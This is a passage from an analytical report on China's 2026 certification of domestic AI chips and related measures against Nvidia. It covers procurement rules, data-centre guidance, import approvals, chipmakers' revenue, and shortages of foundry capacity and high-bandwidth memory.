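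In a Guangxi tender from before the May announcement, the buyer stated its preferences more openly. The tender called for CPUs at least as good as Intel's Xeon 8558 and eight GPUs, each with at least 141GB of memory and 1,979 teraflops at FP16. Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraflops for the H200, a figure that assumes the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches about 800 teraflops and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 about 600, so both would have failed a mandatory requirement.

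A buyer can therefore use technical specifications to exclude listed chips. Universities are probably not among the buyers that must demand listed CPUs, which would give them more freedom to do this than ministries have. They also have more reason to, because researchers often depend on software written for Nvidia's chips. If the ministry extended the requirement to AI chips but kept the same group of buyers, purchases like the one in Henan could continue.

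### State-owned companies and Document 79

The Ministry of Finance's standards and the 20 per cent deduction do not directly bind state-owned companies such as banks and power companies, even if the state owns them entirely. This is because the Beijing tender defines a government buyer as a state organ, public institution or social organisation that makes purchases under the procurement law, and these companies are none of these.

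In March 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the commission that supervises central state-owned companies had issued a directive called Document 79 in September 2022. According to the newspaper, the commission ordered state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027 and to report their progress every quarter. People familiar with the order said it was so sensitive that officials and executives could read it but not copy it.

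The directive very probably exists. A major newspaper described it in detail, and Chinese brokerages have discussed the same document and deadline, though these sources may partly rely on one another. The directive's exact terms are much less certain because the commission has not published the text. It is unclear whether 2027 is a binding deadline for every system, what exceptions companies can obtain, and what happens to companies that miss the deadline.

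The connection to AI chips is even weaker. The Wall Street Journal described an order covering software for email, human resources, business management and similar uses. New software may need new servers, and those servers need CPUs and operating systems, so the list can help a company choose replacements. But the order dates from before chatbots created much of today's demand for AI chips. A bank that buys its first large AI system is also adding equipment rather than replacing it, so the purchase might not count towards a replacement target.

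State companies can still adopt the list voluntarily. A parent group might add it to its purchasing rules, or a subsidiary might demand a certificate because it expects questions from auditors. But China Merchants Bank and China Mobile both chose Kunlunxin's P800, which is not on the list. State companies can make a certificate decisive in one tender and ignore it in the next, so a chipmaker has to read each tender's terms to know how much its listing helps.

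## Other Chinese measures against foreign AI chips

Chinese authorities have taken several other steps to move buyers from foreign AI chips to domestic ones, and news coverage often confuses these with the secure-and-reliable list. Different bodies issued them, and some apply to private internet companies that have no reason to consult the list. The authorities gave most of the orders privately, so the evidence comes mainly from anonymous sources. None of the reports mentions a requirement that the domestic chips be on the list.

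### The RTX Pro 6000D instruction

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told large internet companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders for it. The RTX Pro 6000D is a workstation chip that can also do AI work, and Nvidia designed it to stay within American export limits. According to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands.

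The regulator did not publish the instruction, and a foreign ministry spokesman did not confirm it when reporters asked, according to an AFP report on TRT World. But the regulator very probably did issue it, because people familiar with the matter described it to both the Financial Times and Bloomberg, and the two reports agreed on the chip and the regulator.

Some accounts describe a ban on all Nvidia AI chips. They may be based on the first version of the Financial Times story, from which the newspaper later removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The ban is confirmed for only one model. A month earlier, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had taken a milder approach to another Nvidia chip, the H20. It wanted companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to explain why they had chosen the H20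 over a Chinese product, according to Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*.

It is hard to tell whether the September 2025 instruction still applies. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists no revocation date and classifies the legal instrument as unclear, but regulators can let a private instruction lapse without public notice. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The companies evidently did not take the instruction as a ban on every card of this type, though they may still need Beijing's consent to import the cards.

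### The guidance on state-funded data centres

In November 2025 Reuters reported a much broader measure: guidance that new data centres with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) carries the report, which relies on two anonymous sources. How the guidance affects a project depends on how far construction has advanced:

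- If the project is less than 30 per cent complete, the operator has to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them.
- If it is further along, regulators decide case by case.

A project that is 40 per cent complete is therefore not automatically exempt. Reuters did not report how regulators measure completion, which could be by construction work, money spent or equipment installed. Operators usually install servers towards the end of a project, so most of those with projects below the threshold probably had to cancel orders rather than remove hardware.

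The funding condition could apply to many more data centres than the government's own. Reuters found in a review of tenders that AI data-centre projects had received more than $100 billion of state money since 2021, and most Chinese data centres had received some. One suspended project, in a northwestern province, belonged to a private technology company that had received state funds and planned to use Nvidia chips.

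The sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in certain provinces, and did not identify the body behind it. The Cyberspace Administration and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, did not respond to Reuters. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* adds that the authorities had not publicly announced the guidance. It probably existed in some form, since one source described a project that stopped because of it, but the evidence is not strong enough to say definitively that China has banned foreign chips from state-funded data centres.

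The May 2026 certification does not oblige state-funded data centres to buy only listed chips, although some summaries claim it does. The guidance does restrict what they buy, but it came six months before any AI chip was on the list. By Reuters' account, it requires domestic chips, so an operator could comply with chips from Cambricon or Enflame, neither of which had a listed chip. The Beijing Big Data Centre's tender of July 2026 did not ask for a listed AI chip, even though the city was paying for the servers.

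An operator might still use a certificate to persuade a regulator that its chips are domestic. The certificate might not be enough, though, because "domestic" could mean designed in China or manufactured there.

There has been no public sign that the authorities have withdrawn the guidance. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the planning agency was drafting a related plan for a national network of AI data centres, costing about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the network, and that the sites would form one connected system by 2028. Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80 per cent of the core technology, including AI chips.

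The 80 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with a total ban on foreign AI chips. The draft may allow some foreign chips, or the remaining 20 per cent may consist of other equipment. The figure refers to the share of Chinese technology, not of certified products.

### Electricity discounts

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in provinces with many data centres, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. Data centres with foreign chips do not qualify, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

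The discounts came after technology companies complained to regulators that chips from makers such as Huawei and Cambricon were raising their power costs. Most Chinese chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. The provinces also had their own reason to offer discounts. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* describes them as competing for large data-centre projects by offering cheap energy and cash.

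A discount of up to half can do more than cover the extra power. Suppose that a domestic system uses *r* times as much electricity as a foreign one for the same work, and that the discount is *d*. If both would otherwise pay the same price for power, the domestic system's bill is

*r* × (1 − *d*)

times the foreign one's. With the full 50 per cent discount, the two bills are equal when the domestic system uses twice as much electricity. If it used 50 per cent more, its bill would be 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the foreign one, or a quarter lower. With a discount of only 20 per cent, the same system would cost 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much to power, so the exact discount matters a great deal. Tom's Hardware gave it as a flat 50 per cent, but the other accounts describe that as the maximum.

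The discounts do not require anyone to buy Chinese chips. They matter most to companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which run large data centres and have little need for a government certificate. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the subsidies had recently increased, and no later report suggests that the provinces have ended them.

### The ministry's supplier list

In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had added domestic AI processors to its Information Technology Innovation List, which guides purchases by government agencies, public institutions and state-owned companies. Of the other Chinese measures, this is the one most easily confused with the secure-and-reliable list. The ministry had not published the Innovation List, but several agencies and state companies had already received it, according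 to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*. Officials had previously urged these buyers to support domestic chipmakers, but had never given them written instructions about AI chips.

Reports differ on which companies were on the list. The Financial Times wrote that the ministry had added processors from "Chinese groups including Huawei and Cambricon". Stratfor, which mentions other companies, is closer to that wording than Tom's Hardware, which names only those two. The list probably included other companies, but their names are not public.

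Tom's Hardware later described the May certification as a big expansion, from two companies in December to seven. The same article noted that the ministry's list was a separate mechanism, so the comparison does not measure growth. The December number was also probably higher than two.

The testing centres grade individual products and publish the results, while the ministry sends its list directly to buyers as purchasing guidance. The ministry's criteria are not public, and it is unclear whether the ministry approves particular chips or a company's whole range. Huawei is the only company known to be on both lists, since the only known entries on the ministry's list are Huawei and Cambricon.

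The ministry's list may influence state purchases more directly than the certificates do, but state buyers do not necessarily use the chips they buy. An executive at a state-owned financial institution told the Financial Times that it had set aside 100 million yuan ($14 million) in 2025 for domestic AI chips from the list, but that most of the Chinese chips it had bought were idle. Its trading models ran on Nvidia hardware, and moving them to Huawei's chips would have meant rewriting code in an unfamiliar language. This is only one institution, and trading software is probably harder to move than a popular chatbot model. Still, the account suggests that sales to state buyers can overstate how much the chips are used.

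The executive's timing is slightly odd, because the ministry had only "recently" added AI chips to the list, yet the institution had already bought some and left most idle. The institution may have had an early version of the list. The list does not appear to have been officially published since, so outsiders cannot check whether the ministry has added the companies that passed the assessment in 2026.

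### The planning agency's statement

On 22 May 2026, four days before the first AI chips received their certificates, National Development and Reform Commission spokesperson Li Chao said China was guiding domestic large models to adapt more to domestic computing chips, according to *NDRC*, a People's Daily Online report (Xu, 2026). The stated aim was self-reliance and control over the technology.

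Caixin's *Business Brief (May 25)* (2026) reported that the agency "will" do this. In Xu's account, Li presented it as part of an approach China has consistently followed, along with safety and the use of AI across the economy. The policy statement included no deadline, target or penalty, and did not mention certified chips.

The statement targets model developers, while most of the other measures affect people who buy or operate chips. If developers adapted their models earlier, it would be cheaper to switch to any domestic chip, including one without a certificate.

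At the end of July, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) said that work to adapt Chinese models and chips to each other was speeding up and that the first fully domestic cluster of 100,000 AI cards had begun operating, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). Wallstreetcn gives no figures for how many models had been adapted or how well they ran.

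### The treatment of Nvidia imports

Beijing also controls how many Nvidia chips enter the country. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, but China then became the main obstacle. In January 2026 Chinese authorities were reportedly telling customs agents not to admit the chips, although HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* also reported a softer position later that month. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

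China's planning agency must approve each Nvidia H200 purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, in Hong Kong.

The Information, a technology publication, reported in July that officials were prepared to approve limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. They wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. This division makes sense because inference is easier to move to domestic chips, while the H200 has advantages in training that Chinese chips have not matched.

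Reuters found that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries. The shortage pushed up prices on the mainland's unofficial market, where an eight-card H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) at the end of October, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

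On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed generation of chips, which includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of those products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

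Many of the chips Nvidia sold for that revenue were probably still in Hong Kong. At the earlier unofficial price of about $300,000 for an eight-card server, $2.4 billion would buy 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips. Nvidia's own price per chip was probably lower, so it probably sold more than that. A few deliveries of 10,000 chips to the mainland would account for only part of the total.

In early December 2026, China had not published a general ban on the H200, but it had not approved large-scale imports and Nvidia was no longer shipping. Washington had also tightened its rules in November, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two governments' policies. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* attributes those companies' latest change of plans to the new American restrictions on renting Nvidia computing power abroad, not to an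 order from Beijing.

### The measures beside the list

"No known withdrawal" in the table means only that no public report of one has appeared.

| Measure | Issuing body | Whom it affects | Is the text public? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-and-reliable list (AI chips since May 2026) | The two testing centres | Makers that apply; buyers if a rule or tender requires a listing | Yes, the results | In force, with 11 AI chips |
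| RTX Pro 6000D instruction (September 2025) | Cyberspace Administration | Large internet companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance | No | No known withdrawal |
| Data-centre guidance (reported November 2025) | Not identified | New data centres with any state funding, possibly only in some provinces | No | No known withdrawal |
| Electricity discounts (reported November 2025) | Local governments, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Large data centres that use domestic chips | Unclear | No known withdrawal |
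| Supplier list (AI chips reported December 2025) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Government agencies, public institutions and state-owned companies | No | Apparently still unpublished |
| Statement on adapting models (May 2026) | National Development and Reform Commission | Developers of Chinese AI models | Yes | Continuing policy, with no stated target or penalty |
| H200 import approvals (2026) | National Development and Reform Commission | Companies that want to import the chip | No | No large-scale approval; Nvidia has stopped shipping |

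## What the certification has changed in sales and supply

The first AI chips entered the list while these other measures were pushing in the same direction and demand for AI chips was growing almost everywhere. Nobody appears to have published sales figures for certified chips bought by state-linked buyers, before or after 26 May. The available evidence, from share prices, company accounts and reports about who buys from whom, suggests that by early December 2026 the certificates had affected sales much less than the shortage of Nvidia chips had, and had not increased supply.

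### The share-price reaction

On the morning of 27 May, the day after the notice, Iluvatar CoreX's shares rose by as much as 12 per cent in Hong Kong and Biren's by more than 9 per cent, according to Sing Tao Headline, which linked the rises to the announcement. These highs came before 11:23 am, so they do not show whether the gains lasted until the close.

The share price rises are reasonable evidence that investors had not fully expected the result and thought it would help the two companies. A better test would compare these rises with how shares in Cambricon and other makers without a certified chip moved the same morning. If those shares rose just as much, something other than the certificates was probably moving the whole sector.

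The size of the share price rises is weak evidence of future sales. *科創板六姊妹市值破2.2兆人民幣* (陳, 2026) put Iluvatar's market value at about 104 billion yuan at the end of April and its 2025 revenue at 1.03 billion. If its value was similar a month later, a 12 per cent rise added about 12 billion yuan, or about 12 times its 2025 revenue. Investors were probably betting on domestic chips generally replacing Nvidia's as much as on government orders.

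Both companies' shares also move a great deal without any news about certification. Iluvatar's more than tripled between January and July, according to The Next Web's *Iluvatar CoreX seeks to raise $850m*. On 25 November each company's shares fell by about 18 per cent, as 东方财富网's *港股国产GPU股跌幅扩大* (2026) reported that afternoon. Their certificates had not changed, but investors around the world were selling AI shares, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

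Price changes over the following weeks are even harder to interpret. On 8 June, less than two weeks after the notice, both companies joined the scheme that lets mainland investors buy Hong Kong shares, according to Xinhua Finance (2026). That brought in new buyers for reasons unrelated to the list.

### Third-quarter results

The accounts for July to September 2026 seem at first to show a large benefit from certification.

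| Company | Chip on the May list? | Revenue, Q3 2025 (yuan) | Revenue, Q3 2026 (yuan) | Growth | Increase (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Yes | 83 million | 1.55 billion | 1,774% | 1.47 billion |
| MetaX | Yes | 321 million | 1.50 billion | 367% | 1.18 billion |
| Cambricon | No | 1.73 billion | 3.53 billion | 104% | 1.80 billion |

Cambricon's 2025 revenue comes from VietTimes' *Doanh thu của "ông lớn" chip AI hàng đầu Trung Quốc*. The other figures come from Finanzen.net's *Moore Threads Technology A* (2026) and *MetaX Integrated Circuits öffnete die Bücher zum abgelaufenen Quartal* (2026), and from Cambricon's third-quarter report (2026).

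Both certified companies' revenue grew far faster than Cambricon's in percentage terms, but they started from a much smaller base, and Cambricon added more revenue in yuan than either of them.

Moore Threads' figure also depends on an unusually weak quarter the year before. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) gives revenue of 1.74 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up 147 per cent. Revenue must therefore have been about 700 million in the first half of 2025, an average of 350 million a quarter, before falling to 83 million in the third quarter. Compared with that average, revenue in the latest quarter would have grown by about 340 per cent. Cambricon's revenue made a similar jump, of 1,332 per cent, in the third quarter of 2025, when the list had no category for AI chips.

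All these companies were growing before the May notice. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 160 per cent at Cambricon, 155 per cent at Moore Threads, 75 per cent at MetaX and 68 per cent at Hygon, according to 陳. Moore Threads also won a 660 million yuan order for a computing cluster that quarter. By the third quarter, revenue growth had sped up at Moore Threads and MetaX and slowed at Cambricon. This pattern is consistent with certification having helped, but product cycles could also explain it. MetaX had begun mass production of its C600 early in the year, while Cambricon was still relying on its 590 and had not formally launched the successor.

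The timing also makes a large effect by September unlikely. The Beijing tender, for example, closed only in August and allowed three months for installation. Most purchases that state offices planned around the May list would have appeared in chipmakers' accounts in the fourth quarter or later, unless server makers stocked up in advance.

Among other companies, those with certified chips didn't consistently grow faster either. Iluvatar's first-half revenue rose by 191 per cent, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian news agency Prime (2026). Enflame, which had no certified chip, expected growth of 259 to 289 per cent in the same half-year. Hygon, which had one, grew by only 58 per cent in the first nine months, according to Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026), although Hygon's figures include a large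 CPU business.

American export controls had meanwhile given nearly all Chinese chipmakers room to sell more. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) reports IDC's estimate that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 per cent. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers IDC tracks increased their shipments from a year earlier. Nvidia still had 34 per cent of the market, ahead of Huawei with 28, T-Head with 7, Cambricon with 5, Kunlunxin with 4 and Hygon with 3.

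To estimate the effect of certification, a researcher would need sales to state-linked buyers rather than total revenue. If *C* stands for sales of certified chips to these buyers, *U* for sales of uncertified ones, and 1 and 2 for equal periods before and after May, a simple estimate is

effect = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) − (*U*₂ − *U*₁).

The second bracket removes growth that both groups shared, such as growth caused by the shortage of Nvidia chips. The method assumes the two groups would have grown by the same amount without the list. That assumption would be hard to defend even with the right sales figures, because the companies are few, differ greatly in size, and are at different points in their product cycles.

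### State-linked buyers and cloud companies

Of the companies in the table, MetaX probably has the most to gain from a certificate. Morgan Stanley considers it still heavily dependent on government and regional computing projects, according to Báo Mới's *Các nhà sản xuất chip AI Trung Quốc* (2026). MetaX has won an order from the online retailer JD.com for about 20,000 of its C600A chips, but the bank does not think this is enough to show that the largest cloud companies will use MetaX's chips widely.

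If government projects began to require certified chips, that would protect much of MetaX's existing business from Cambricon and Enflame. But these projects were already buying from MetaX before May, so its dependence on them shows how much a certificate could matter, not how many sales it has brought in so far. Similarly, Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU maker challenges Nvidia in three-year development plan* (2026) described Huawei's Ascend chips in January as widely used by telecoms operators and state-owned companies, four months before any of the chips had a certificate.

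Iluvatar has been moving away from state customers. A source told Reuters that by September 2026 it had doubled its planned shipments to ByteDance for the year to 100,000 chips, and had diverted chips meant for its own use (The Standard, *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, 2026). A year earlier it sold mostly to the Chinese state, The Next Web reports. If the Reuters source is right, much of Iluvatar's growth comes from a private company that has little use for a government certificate.

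Moore Threads is also pursuing private customers. It plans to build a cluster of 100,000 AI cards with JD.com's cloud business, according to ServerNews' *JD Cloud и Moore Threads совместно создадут кластер* (2026). The companies have not said which chip the cluster will use.

Cambricon attributed its first-half growth to closer work with leading financial and internet companies. Three people told Reuters that it was ByteDance's second-largest domestic supplier, after Huawei and ahead of Iluvatar. Their account is hard to reconcile with Cambricon's June denial of bulk sales to internet companies, but it supports the view that Cambricon could do without a certificate.

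Cloud companies care more about what a chip costs to run and whether they can get it. Morgan Stanley analysts wrote in July that Chinese chipmakers were winning orders because their chips produce tokens at competitive prices, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026). In a June survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese technology executives expected to spend 46 per cent of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next 12 months, up from 30 per cent. Many were evaluating chips from Hygon, which was on the list, and Cambricon, which was not.

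The same companies still buy Nvidia's products when they can. Chinese AI and cloud firms had ordered about six million RTX Pro 5500 cards by November, worth about $70 billion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* (2026). They expected to receive only tens of thousands over the next four months. Much of the move to domestic chips therefore seems to be due to availability, and some of it could reverse if Nvidia's supply recovered and Beijing let the chips in.

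### Factory capacity

Certified and uncertified makers compete for the same factories and the same memory. If *D* is the number of working processor dies a company can get, *d* the number in each finished chip, *S* its supply of memory stacks and *s* the number of stacks per chip, its output cannot exceed

*N* = the smaller of *D* ÷ *d* and *S* ÷ *s*.

Suppose a chip uses two dies and four memory stacks. A company with 100,000 dies and 160,000 stacks has enough dies for 50,000 chips but enough memory for only 40,000. Neither more dies nor more orders from ministries would let it make more chips.

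SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces chips at the 7-nanometre level, which most of the better domestic AI chips need. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider its limited capacity a more immediate problem than chip design. SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and could not fully meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). This is only indirect evidence of a shortage at 7 nanometres, because the figure covers all of SMIC's factories and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the surge in demand was mostly for AI-related parts other than processors, such as power-management chips.

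Morgan Stanley estimated in March that China's capacity at 12 nanometres and below would rise from about 8,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 20,000 in 2027 and 42,000 in 2028, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI*. A wafer is the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) describes a plan by Chinese chipmakers in February to go from under 20,000 advanced wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. The two sources may define "advanced" differently, but the bank clearly expected slower progress.

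Wafers are only useful if enough of their dies work. A simple model of yield, the share of dies without a fatal defect, is

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *k*),

where *A* is the area of a die and *k* the average number of defects per unit of area. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, for example, 74 per cent of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would work, but only 17 per cent of AI chips measuring six. Designers can rescue some damaged dies by switching off the faulty parts, so real yields are better than this, but large dies are still harder to make.

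SMIC also cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns, so it has to build up those patterns in several passes with older equipment, and each pass can introduce errors. SMIC already uses its newest process, N+3, to make a Huawei phone processor. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields if SMIC uses the process for the much larger chips in data centres. Morgan Stanley forecasts that yields will improve to about 50 per cent by 2030.

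The shortage could last for most of the first certificates' term, which ends in May 2029. In November, Zhao said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026).

### The shortage of memory

High-bandwidth memory is probably the tighter limit at the moment, at least for Huawei. In December 2024 the United States banned exports of this memory to China, which cut Chinese chipmakers off from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three dominant producers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, calls memory the binding constraint on Huawei and estimates that the company will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With Chinese-made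 memory alone, the figure could stay around 1 per cent through 2028.

Chinese memory makers are not ready to fill the gap. CXMT, China's largest maker of the memory chips that go into the stacks, has sent samples of the HBM3E generation to several AI chip designers. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its output works, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). As of November, no Chinese company was producing high-bandwidth memory in volume.

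Chipmakers have turned to the grey market for memory. Morgan Stanley found that a 36GB module of HBM3E cost more than $4,000 there, compared with about $500 before the shortage. A chip with 144GB needs four modules, so its memory would cost over $16,000 instead of about $2,000.

Buyers are already paying for this. Reuters reported these price changes in September:

| Product | Earlier price (yuan) | September 2026 (yuan) |
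|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C board | About 90,000 in January | Over 110,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR card | About 60,000 in January | Over 80,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT card | About 17 to 33 per cent lower in July, depending on the contract | Over 250,000 |

Certification did not protect buyers from price increases. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent over two months, and MetaX and Iluvatar made similar increases.

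The companies' accounts show the same pressure. Moore Threads' gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell by eight percentage points to 54 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Its operations used 3.3 billion yuan in cash, which IT之家's *摩尔线程 2026 年前三季度归母净利润 3769.73 万元* (2026) attributes largely to stockpiling and expanded production. Cambricon's inventories grew from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion in September, and its advance payments quadrupled to 3 billion.

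When supply is this short, certification mainly affects who gets the chips. A ministry that insists on a certified chip may take one that a cloud company would otherwise have bought. A chipmaker can also favour the cloud company, as Iluvatar apparently did when it diverted chips to ByteDance.

### Does guaranteed demand build an industry?

Supporters of substitution argue that domestic chips will improve only if people use them. Steady state orders give a young company money for research and engineers. Its customers find faults, and programmers have a reason to support the chip. In time the product becomes good enough to sell to buyers who have a choice. Global Times (2026) quotes the industry analyst Ma Jihua making much of the same argument. He expects customer feedback to improve performance, software and stability, and sales of inference chips to help pay for better training chips.

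Iluvatar may be the best example of state demand making a chipmaker competitive, since it went from selling mostly to the state to supplying ByteDance in large numbers. Research spending has also risen, with Moore Threads spending 1.34 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 56 per cent. But Cambricon raised its own research spending by 45 per cent without a certificate, and ByteDance might not have ordered so many chips from Iluvatar if it could have bought enough from Nvidia. State demand may have kept some companies going until the shortage gave them a larger market, rather than making them competitive.

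Memory chips may account for much of the 2,850 per cent jump in Chinese chipmakers' first-half profits, which makes the jump weaker evidence of success than it looks. Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* cites it as a sign that Beijing's efforts are working. But the memory maker CXMT alone made 77.6 billion yuan in that half-year, largely because of a worldwide shortage, while Cambricon made 2.3 billion and Moore Threads was still losing money.

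In *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China, criticises Beijing for pushing companies towards chips that are worse and scarcer than Western ones, with electricity subsidies to offset their inefficiency. All the makers depend on SMIC, whose projected output is a fraction of domestic demand. Wendy Chang, a senior analyst at MERICS, calls the policy a "giant bet" that Chinese technology can compete and that AI development will not suffer.

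Supporters usually answer the first complaint by saying that weaker chips can work together in large numbers. At Shanghai's AI summit in July, Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX showed systems that can link tens of thousands of chips. Zhipu, a Chinese model developer, says it ran its GLM-5.3-Flash model entirely on 100,000 domestic chips during a trial and processed 62 trillion tokens. The trial is good evidence that Chinese hardware can serve a modern model to many users.

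But MERICS points out that using more chips for each job makes the second complaint worse. Huawei increased its shipments from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later, so supply can grow quickly despite the limits, but it would have to keep growing for years to catch up with demand. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave its output below half of Nvidia's.

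The critics have the stronger evidence on training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Zhipu's trial involved running a finished model, so it doesn't show whether the chips can handle training.

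The two sides disagree partly because they have different buyers in mind. A ministry that runs a popular model to draft documents gives up relatively little by using a domestic chip, and it gains a supplier that Washington cannot easily cut off. A company trying to build the best possible model gives up much more. Morgan Stanley's position seems sensible: policy can provide the initial push, but Chinese makers will have to prove that their chips are economical and profitable to keep growing after 2028.

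### Tighter American controls in late 2026

Until the autumn, critics could point out that Beijing was worsening the shortage by holding back Nvidia H200s that Washington had licensed. This weakened the argument that domestic chips were necessary.

The latest US export controls have strengthened that argument again. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences for certain transfers of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Two days earlier, Nvidia had forecast no data-centre computing revenue from China in its next quarter. Leading Chinese developers have responded by saying they will adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, according to a brokerage report described in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026).

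If Nvidia's chips are unavailable anyway, a rule that favours domestic ones restricts buyers less. But the controls also make domestic chips scarcer. Developers who used to rent Nvidia chips abroad will now compete with state-linked buyers for domestic ones, and Washington has further restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced foundries. Investors expect Huawei's monthly capacity for its Ascend 950 and 960 to rise from tens of thousands of chips to more than 100,000, but Huawei has not confirmed this.

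The new rules will also make the next company results harder to interpret. The fourth quarter is the first in which many purchases planned around the May list could appear in chipmakers' accounts, and in the same quarter cloud companies began replacing the computing power they had rented abroad.
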